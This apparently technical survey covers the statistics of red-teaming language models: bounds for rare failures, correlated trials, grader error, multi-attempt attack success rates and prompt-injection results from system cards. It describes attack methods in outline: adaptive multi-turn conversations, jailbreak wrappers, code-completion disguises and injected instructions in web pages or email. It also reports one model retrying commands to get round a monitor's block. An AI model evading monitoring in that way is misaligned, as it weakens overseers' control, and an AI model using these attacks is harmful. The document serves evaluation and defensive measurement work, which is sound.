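| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Two of these suites are in the table only for their size. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. For the other three, a clean run is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% and weak evidence against 0.1%, which is consistent with the likelihood ratios. A clean run on AdvBench puts the rate below 0.57%. Rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are both below that bound, so the run barely distinguishes between them.

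### Testing Kaur's assumptions

These figures assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten variants each, and the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the red team has effectively run only 52 independent trials. A run with no failures then favours a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by a factor of 1.3 instead of 13.7, and a model with a 1% failure rate passes 59% of the time instead of 0.5%. Real prompts are rarely correlated this strongly, but Kaur notes that any positive correlation within groups makes a run with no failures more likely at a given failure rate, so the tables show the best case.

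The comparison between a clean run and a single failure also depends heavily on the choice of p/2 as the lower rate. One failure favours the higher rate by at most the ratio of the two rates, which is two in Kaur's comparison. If the alternative to a rate of 0.1% is instead 0.001%, one failure in 520 trials favours the higher rate by a factor of about 60, while a clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.7. The value of p at which the two results are equally informative rises from 0.13% to about 0.45%. A tester trying to show that a new safeguard cut failures a hundredfold should therefore take a single failure much more seriously than Kaur's table suggests.

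One way to loosen the assumption is to fix only the acceptable rate, p₀, and ask which higher rates a clean run counts strongly against. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the formula. For a shift in the odds by a factor of F, the lowest such rate is

1 − (1 − p₀) × (1/F)^(1/n)

A run of 520 trials with no failures is about ten times as likely at an acceptable failure rate of 0.05% as at a rate of 0.49%. The tester can then report that the run is strong evidence against rates of 0.49% and above, and leave open the rates between 0.05% and 0.49%.

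Kaur concludes that for some harms no benchmark of feasible size is informative. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, seeing no failures can't shift the odds by even a factor of two when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The arithmetic is right, but the 100,000-trial ceiling is an assumption about cost. Automated sampling can exceed it. Angell and colleagues, for example, drew more than three million responses per model, though from only 313 queries. Human experts can run far fewer trials, so Kaur's argument applies to their campaigns at much higher failure rates.

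### Certifying whole conversations

The exact bound also works when an attack takes several messages, provided each whole conversation counts as one trial. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and call the resulting intervals certificates (*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, accepted at ICLR 2026).

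For each goal they had three language models write milder questions around it, often about a related person. For a goal about explosives, the questions might concern Alfred Nobel. They kept 100 questions per goal and linked those that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates. Four sets of rules then turned the questions into random conversations of five messages:

- Pick questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak to each one.
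- Follow links from one question to the next.
- Follow links, but end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- Move towards the goal when the model answers and back towards safer questions when it refuses.

For each goal and set of rules, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether the responses were catastrophic, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The last set of rules reacts to the model, so the messages within a conversation depend on one another, but the interval remains valid because each conversation starts fresh under the same rules. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 cybercrime goals.

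| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Questions adapted to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |

The jailbreaks worked best on the weakest models, while adapting to refusals worked better on gpt-oss and Claude. On the chemical and biological goals, Claude's median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four sets of rules, which is the interval for one catastrophic conversation in 50.

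Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are far too few to show that it is safe. DeepSeek's lower limit of 72% is a strong result. Nova had no failures, and its upper limit of 7.1% is the lowest possible with 50 trials. A one-sided bound below 1% for a single goal would take 299 conversations without a failure. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals seemed to stabilise there, but for a model that rarely fails, the upper limit keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

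They also compared the intervals with simpler tests. For DeepSeek on cybercrime, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rules. It exceeded the failure rate on a fixed set of five-question conversations by that margin in only 22. Most of the extra risk therefore came from asking several questions in a row, and an ordinary multi-turn test would also have found it.

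Each certificate covers only five-message conversations that follow the stated rules for one goal, as judged by GPT-4o. A median over 40 goals does not guarantee the result for any single goal.

Longer conversations are hard to certify from results on single messages. If a tester knows only that each reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that every reply is safe falls to 95% over five replies and 61% over 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter limits by dividing conversations into modes and bounding the chance of harm within each mode and in moves between them, but this requires a model of how conversations develop. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which bounds the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts, warns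 that audits don't test such modelling assumptions, and that changing them can substantially change the number of attempts a certificate allows.

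## Correcting for related trials and grading errors

The exact bound assumes that trials are independent and that the grader is always right. Red teams often break the first assumption by sampling each prompt many times, and the second by using a language model as the grader.

Suppose a red team takes 100 prompts from an attack generator, samples 100 responses to each and sees no failures. Counting these as 10,000 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%. But if 1% of the generator's prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the true failure rate is 1%, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the run includes none of the bad prompts. The red team would then report a bound more than 30 times lower than the true rate.

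Treating each prompt as one trial gives a bound of 2.95% on the share of prompts that would fail at least once in 100 samples. This also bounds the failure rate per response, because the chance that a single response fails can't exceed the chance that at least one of 100 does. The bound holds no matter how similar the responses to a prompt are. The 0.03% bound is still valid for the average failure rate of those 100 prompts, but it doesn't cover the next 100 from the generator.

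### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

Between these two extremes, the right bound depends on the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which measures how alike the outcomes from one prompt are:

ρ = (variance of the elicitation probability between prompts) / [μ(1 − μ)]

Here μ is the overall failure rate. If all prompts are equally likely to fail, ρ is 0. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the measured failure rate exceeds that of independent trials by a factor known as the design effect:

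design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1 and 100 responses per prompt, the design effect is 10.9, so 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 917 independent ones. The formula also applies to prompts that share a template or an attack family. In an example from Kaur, 25 prompts per template with ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

Measured correlations can be much higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompt templates. The median ρ was 0.74, and about 80% of problems passed all five runs or failed all five. Treating every run as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems of the same kind, but about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested. These were coding tasks at a temperature of 0.3, and repeated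 answers would probably agree less at a higher temperature. A red team therefore has to estimate ρ from its own runs.

A run with no failures gives no information about ρ. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment on poisoned agent memory in which the outcome of interest occurred in none of 141 trials. Early drafts gave an upper bound of 2.65% on its rate. But the trials came from only nine configurations, and treating each configuration as one trial raises the bound to 29.9%. The final version also lists the bound for assumed values of ρ: 8.8% at 0.1, 27.1% at 0.5 and 41.7% at 1. The last figure exceeds 29.9% because the configurations contributed unequal numbers of trials, which leaves the equivalent of only 5.4 independent trials.

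That experiment's plan required at least ten configurations and a bound of 20% or less. By the same method, ten configurations without an event give a bound of about 28%, and reaching 20% takes 16. Test planners can calculate this beforehand.

### Beta-binomial models, mixed models and resampling

The design effect corrects the variance of the measured rate, but the chance of a run with no failures depends on the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. A beta-binomial model makes that distribution explicit. It assumes that each prompt's elicitation probability comes from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, so that μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that one prompt produces no failures in m responses is

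Π (from i = 0 to m − 1) (b + i) / (a + b + i)

To get the 95% bound for n prompts, the tester fixes ρ and finds the μ at which this probability, raised to the power n, equals 0.05. The table compares this bound with the exact bound for the effective number of trials, for 100 prompts with 100 responses each.

| ρ | Design effect | Bound from effective number of trials | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
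| 0 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.5% | 0.58% |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

Kaur advises against putting an effective number of trials into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends reporting both the exact bound on the raw counts and a beta-binomial bound. This advice is sound when there are enough failures to check how well the beta-binomial model fits. With no failures, the beta-binomial bound depends on an assumed ρ and an assumed shape for the distribution of failure rates across prompts, and it can be too low. Suppose 1.5% of prompts fail one time in ten and the rest never fail. Then ρ is again about 0.1 and the overall failure rate is 0.15%. A run of 100 prompts has a 22% chance of including none of the prompts that can fail. In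 that case, the beta-binomial bound would be 0.13%, which is below the true rate, while the cruder figure of 0.33% would still be above it.

A red team can use the same beta distribution to predict failures over more attempts than it has made, and the distribution's shape matters even more for these predictions.

Mixed models can handle several levels of grouping at once. A simple one for red-teaming is

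log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + effect of the attack family + effect of the prompt

where the model treats the family and prompt effects as random draws and estimates their variances. NIST shows why separating the variances is useful. On two reasoning tasks, a set of language models averaged about 83%. Their answers to each individual question were more consistent on the first task, which used small tables of data, but scores varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore add less information on the first task than on the second. With no failures at all, the best-fitting baseline in such a model is minus infinity, so the tester needs a prior or a simpler method.

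Resampling requires fewer assumptions. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's responses together, then recomputes the failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a run of 100 prompts with 100 responses each has ten failures, a rate of 0.1%. If the failures come from ten different prompts, the standard error is 0.03%, about the same as for independent trials. If all ten come from one prompt, the standard error is 0.1%.

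But resampling can't produce prompts worse than those in the test. With one failing prompt, 95% of the resampled rates are at or below 0.3%, but the exact bound on the share of prompts that fail at least once is 4.66%. So resampling is safer for comparing models that fail often than for bounding a rare failure.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

For a claim about a population of prompts, testing new prompts is usually better than repeating the same ones. If 10,000 responses contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% when each response is to a different prompt. If the tester assumes nothing about ρ, the bound rises to 0.3% for ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts and to 2.95% for 100 responses to each of 100 prompts.

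Repeats are more worthwhile when a good prompt is expensive, for example because an expert has to write it. If a prompt costs c_p and each graded response costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the most precise number of responses per prompt can be written as

m = √[ (1 − ρ)/ρ × c_p/c_g ]

If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, the formula gives about six responses per prompt at ρ = 0.74 and 30 at ρ = 0.1. If they cost the same, it gives one response per prompt at ρ = 0.74 and three at ρ = 0.1. The formula minimises the variance of an estimated rate, so it is less useful for a test that expects no failures.

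Even unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ compared with a single run. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14%. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to measure ρ, and that two or three runs per problem are enough to do so. A red team would need more when failures are rare, because two or three runs would seldom include a failure.

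A team that runs out of prompts can reword the ones it has before rerunning them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tests this on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the most efficient plan used all 200 available questions first and then added new wordings. New wordings may matter even more in red-teaming, where they can greatly change the elicitation probability.

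Repeats are more useful when the claim covers only a fixed set of prompts. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them, and use disagreements between repeats to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

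Another option is Neyman allocation, which *Position* (2025) applies to language models. Evaluators run a small pilot, then give each question further samples in proportion to how much its results varied. This can badly undersample prompts that rarely fail. A prompt that fails once in 100 attempts has a 90% chance of showing no failures in a pilot of ten, and the formula would then give it no further samples.

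### What grading errors do to a rare failure rate

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. When failures are rare, even a grader with high specificity raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, about 10 would be real failures and about 500 would be false alarms. The share of flagged outputs would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 50.

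Graders in published safety tests have made far more errors than that:

- For a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that their combination of grading models missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. They had tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms.
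- In FAR.AI's technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their grader with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless outputs and missed 23.6% of real failures. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.
- For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that a widely used grader had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

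The last result doesn't give the grader's false-alarm rate, because nobody labelled the outputs it left unflagged. The claim in the title doesn't give it either. Four other graders performed only slightly better than chance, but on outputs that had already fooled or triggered the first grader, which are harder to judge than ordinary refusals. The audit shows how repeated sampling inflates attack success. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and counted the request as broken if the grader flagged any of them. On one model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

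Adding more verdicts from models doesn't reliably correct grading errors. In the same audit, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Repeated verdicts from one grader are also correlated, like repeated responses to one prompt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

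### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a tester knows the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct the failure rate. With a true failure rate p, the expected share of flagged outputs is

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with 10 real failures, suppose the sensitivity is 80%. The grader flags eight real failures and 500 harmless outputs, so f is 0.508%. Subtracting the 0.5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.795 recovers the true rate of 0.01%.

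The trouble is that this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and neither is known exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of graded outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled to measure the grader's errors. With 2,000 harmless and 50 harmful labelled outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.2%, 20 times the true failure rate, and 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would leave a standard error of 0.028%, nearly three times the true rate.

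The corrected rate can also be negative. The MLCommons grader flagged 18.65% of responses under attack, less than half its measured false-alarm rate of 37.9%, so the formula gives a failure rate of −42%. If the grader flags real failures at least as often as harmless outputs, its false-alarm rate on the benchmark can't have been above 18.65%. So the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured on their human-labelled responses don't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The 859 labelled responses came from only 15 original requests, and responses to the same request tend to raise the same grading problems.

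Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works if failures are more common in the test than among the labelled outputs, whereas some alternatives become biased. But this requires the grader's error rates to stay the same, and in FAR.AI's test they varied by domain and by model. They can also vary by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may cause confused answers that graders mistake for harmful ones. A tester who reuses error rates from an earlier model or attack assumes that such differences don't matter.

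One alternative, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference in the grader's flag rate between that sample and the full test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes both PPI++ and the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is unstable when the grader is poor because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which PPI++ avoids. But if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

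Sometimes the claim is only that the failure rate is below a threshold α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the result, comparing the share of flagged outputs with

(1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × α

With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a model that fails at a threshold rate of 1% would have 3.04% of its outputs flagged, while a model that never fails would have 2.3% flagged. A few thousand outputs are enough to distinguish these two rates if the error rates are known precisely. With a threshold of 0.01%, the flagged rate would be 2.307%, which is practically impossible to distinguish from 2.3%.

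### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

When failures are rare, it is better to have people review every flagged output. In the example, they would read about 508 outputs and find the eight real failures, which removes the need to estimate the specificity. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should check each failure they confirm. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless outputs, they would add five false failures to the eight real ones.

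Reviewing only flagged outputs can't find the failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated grader reported no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for these misses, because with no flags its estimate is zero or negative whatever the grader's sensitivity. Testers therefore also need to audit a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

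Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of the 99,492 unflagged outputs in the example. Only two of the 99,492 are real failures, so the audit has about a 6% chance of including at least one. If it finds none, the 97.5% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged outputs is 0.12%. Adding the 97.5% bound of 0.016% for the eight confirmed failures gives a combined 95% bound of 0.14%, which is 14 times the true rate. By the rule of three, a bound that relies on the audit alone can't be much lower than 3 divided by the number of audited outputs.

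*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) interprets such an audit correctly. Reviewers checked equal numbers of attacks graded as successes and as failures, and every error they found was a false alarm. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the grader never misses a successful attack.

An audit sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs also needs reweighting, because unflagged outputs are usually much more common in the full run. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. Reviewers check 100 flagged outputs and find 90 failures, then check 100 unflagged ones and find one. The grader caught 90 of the 91 failures in the sample, but scaling these rates to the full run gives about 900 caught and 990 missed, a sensitivity of only 48%. FAR.AI balanced part of its sample this way, so its overall error rates may differ from those in an ordinary run. For two models that rarely failed, it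 instead labelled 100 random outputs each. This avoids the weighting problem, but 100 outputs are too few to measure the miss rate.

Reviewers can also group the unflagged outputs by the grader's score and check more of the borderline ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the estimate remains valid even if the scores are poorly calibrated, provided reviewers choose outputs at random within each group and weight each group by its size. Reviewers still have to sample the outputs that the grader scores as clearly safe, since that group is usually the largest and may contain kinds of failure that the grader misses.

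### How misses widen a clean bound

Testers can get a tighter bound by measuring the grader's sensitivity on known failures. If people review every flag, a trial produces a confirmed failure with probability Se × p. After n independent trials with no confirmed failures, the 95% upper bound is therefore

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / Se

For 3,000 trials, a perfect grader gives 0.10%. A sensitivity of 76.4%, FAR.AI's overall figure, gives 0.13%, and one of 20% gives 0.50%.

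The sensitivity is itself an estimate, so the calculation should use its lower limit. If the grader flags 45 of 50 known failures, the point estimate is 90%, but the exact 97.5% lower limit is 78%. Dividing the 97.5% upper bound for the trials, 0.123%, by 0.78 gives 0.16%. Using 97.5% for both bounds keeps the combined chance of error to at most 5%. In the earlier example, with eight confirmed failures in 100,000 outputs, the same method gives a bound of 0.02%, compared with 0.14% from the random audit. The bound is lower because this method assumes that the grader is as good at catching failures in the test as it was on the 50 known ones. Those 50 should come from different prompts and involve the same kinds of attack and harm as the test. A random audit is still useful for finding failures that they don't represent.

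A red team can combine the corrections for grading errors and related trials. For common failures, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a procedure that a red team could adapt. It resamples the clusters, draws new values of sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, and repeats these steps 10,000 times. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a red team shouldn't treat such a zero as evidence of safety.

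The exact method is simpler for a run with no confirmed failures. With 100 prompts and 100 responses each, counting each prompt as one trial gives a 97.5% upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate. Dividing that by the 78% lower limit on the grader's sensitivity gives 4.6%, about 150 times the 0.03% bound that comes from treating the responses as independent and the grader as perfect.

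## Reporting results over several attempts

If a model fails on 2 of 20 samples of a prompt, its observed failure rate is 10%. A user who sends the prompt once faces roughly that risk. An attacker who can send it five times and needs only one harmful answer will succeed much more often. Testers therefore use measures that score k attempts together, and the choice of measure and k can change which of two systems looks safer.

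### Four measures

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues popularised it in their 2021 paper introducing Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. The metric suits programming because a programmer can run all k programs against tests and keep one that passes.

*Pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents handle customer-service requests. A company can't discard the conversations in which its agent made a mistake, so it needs the agent to succeed every time. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%, while its pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is almost 100%.

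*Worst-of-k* applies the same idea to graded scores. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, scores each response against criteria written by doctors. Its worst-of-k result is the lowest score among k responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If every score is either 0 or 1, worst-of-k equals pass^k.

For attacks, *ASR@k* is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It has the same formula as pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of success on each attempt, because both measure whether at least one attempt succeeds. But a success counts in the model's favour under pass@k and against it under ASR@k, so raising k makes a coding model look better and a safety-trained model look worse. In tests of dangerous capabilities, pass@k is itself a measure of risk, because a model that breaks into a simulated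 network in one of ten attempts is useful to a criminal who can run it ten times.

If a refusal counts as a success, pass^k is 1 − ASR@k. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this version for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. (A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a model.) When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

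### Estimating ASR@k

A tester can measure ASR@5 by making five attempts per prompt and counting the prompts with at least one failure, but this gives only a yes or a no for each prompt. Taking n samples per prompt, with n larger than k, can give a more precise estimate of ASR@k, and the tester can use the same samples for every smaller k.

Suppose c of the n samples are failures. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain no failure. The share of groups with at least one failure is

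1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of 20 samples are failures and k = 5, then 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain no failure. That is 55.3%, so the estimate of ASR@5 is 44.7%. If fewer than k samples are safe, every group contains a failure and the estimate is 100%.

This estimator, which Chen and colleagues used for pass@k, is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests equals the true value. Any k of the n independent samples are equivalent to a run of k attempts, so each group of k has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing no failure. The expected fraction of groups without a failure is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

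A common shortcut puts the observed rate into the formula for a known p, which gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. This shortcut underestimates on average. If the prompt's true elicitation probability is 10%, the correct answer is 41.0%, and the shortcut gives that answer when the test finds two failures. But its underestimates in tests with fewer failures outweigh its overestimates in tests with more, so it averages 37.8% over many tests of 20 samples. The unbiased estimator averages 41.0%.

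When there are no failures, both methods give an estimate of zero for any k. For a single prompt, a tester can instead put the exact upper bound on p into the formula. After n clean samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on ASR@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

Twenty clean samples give an upper bound of 53% on ASR@5 and 95% on ASR@20. Lowering the ASR@5 bound to 14% takes 100 clean samples. The estimator also works only up to k = n, so forecasts for more attempts than the tester made need further assumptions.

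Worst-of-k has a similar estimator. When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the lowest in C(n − i, k − 1) of the C(n, k) possible groups of k, so a tester weights it by that share. Five responses that score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have an average of 0.64 and a worst-of-2 of 0.48.

### Why the average rate is not enough

A tester has to apply the estimator to each prompt separately and then average the results, because sets of prompts with the same average failure rate can have very different values of ASR@k. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, ASR@100 is 63%. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, ASR@100 is 1%. If elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, ASR@100 is about 20%.

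If attempts on each prompt are independent and the average failure rate is μ, ASR@k lies between μ and 1 − (1 − μ)^k. It reaches the upper limit when all prompts are equally likely to fail. Using a pooled average as μ in the upper-limit formula therefore gives the highest ASR@k that the average allows.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Depth, Not Breadth* where the two measures give conflicting results. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with two defences. The first, SAGE, wraps each request in an instruction telling the model to judge it before answering. The second, LlamaGuard-3-8B, is a separate model that blocks requests it classifies as harmful.

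| Defence | Attempts stopped | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

SAGE looks about 20 times safer than LlamaGuard on the average rate, but the two defences are about equal on ASR@100. About 20 of the 10,000 attempts against SAGE succeeded, spread over 12 requests, while about 440 of those against LlamaGuard succeeded, concentrated on 10 requests.

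Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that SAGE makes its safety decision as part of the model's randomly sampled answer, so each attempt gives the attacker a new decision. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt will block the hundredth attempt if it blocked the first. When they turned off random sampling, the share of requests that broke the model fell much more steeply with SAGE than without a defence, on all four models they tested. They recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, but they did not measure how much this would slow responses or how many requests it would wrongly block.

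An interval for ASR@k should treat each request, with all its attempts, as one trial. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, an attack that disguised requests as code-completion tasks broke 67 of 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B with SAGE. The exact 95% interval for that result is 57% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues resampled both the requests and the attempts, which gave an interval of 51% to 70%. This interval is lower partly because resampling can leave out rare successes. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, 37% of the resampled sets omit it and count the request as unbroken. Making more than k attempts per request reduces this problem.

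### Choosing k

For a user who asks once, the relevant value is k = 1. This value is also enough to estimate a service's total failures, because the expected total is the failure rate times the number of requests, however the failures are distributed.

A patient attacker can make as many attempts as time, money and accounts allow. Testers rarely know that number, so a curve of ASR@k from k = 1 up to a plausible budget is more useful than a single value. With no defence, the code disguise succeeded on 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B within 100 attempts, and an attack that scrambled letters and words succeeded on 89%. At k = 1, the rates were about 50% and 11%. Someone who saw only the ASR@100 figures would think the attacks were about equally effective, although the second needs many more attempts, which give a provider more chances to notice and suspend the account.

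ASR@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can run malware to see if it works, but a novice may be unable to tell a working chemical procedure from a plausible mistake. Many "successes" are also of little use. Of the 67 requests that broke under SAGE, only 24 produced a response with specific, usable details. The other 43 responses described the harmful activity in general terms or only alluded to it.

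In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The attacker may write the text once and get a new attempt every time an agent opens it. A company estimating its own risk should set k to the number of times its agents are likely to read such text in a given period.

Agents can also make repeated attempts without any attacker. OpenAI tested what its models do after a monitoring model has blocked one of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did. As with an adaptive campaign, each whole run counts as one trial, so k is the number of runs. At a rate of 5%, a company whose agents hit 100 such blocks a day would expect them to try to get around about five.

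The success rate in a red-teaming contest depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the contest organizer Gray Swan, lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million user messages for the company's November 2026 contest, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke anything. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, so nearly all of them would have succeeded if every message had had an independent 2.8% chance. The breaks were concentrated among a minority of people, and perhaps on a minority of targets, so the average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do in 100 messages.

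Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports one policy violation in every 25 chats and attack success rates of 100% for an earlier contest. These figures are consistent if the first is a rate per chat and the second counts a target as broken once any participant has broken it.

### Prompt-injection results in system cards

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts, but not in a common format. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from OpenAI's card of September 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which took the first two from the developers' cards.

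| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's curated attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Known attacks through connected services | 1 | 3.7% |
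| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The rows differ in attacks, tools and safeguards, so they can't be used to rank the models. The two GPT-6 Astra results can't be points on one curve. If 0.21% of attempts succeeded, 15 attempts could break at most 3.1% of scenarios. An ASR@15 of 8.5% requires a single-attempt rate of at least 0.6%, so Gray Swan's attacks must have been more effective against the model than OpenAI's own.

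Without safeguards, the share of scenarios in which Opus 4.6 was broken rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 95% would have been broken after 15 attempts and practically all after 200. Instead, about a fifth were still unbroken after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure by only about a quarter.

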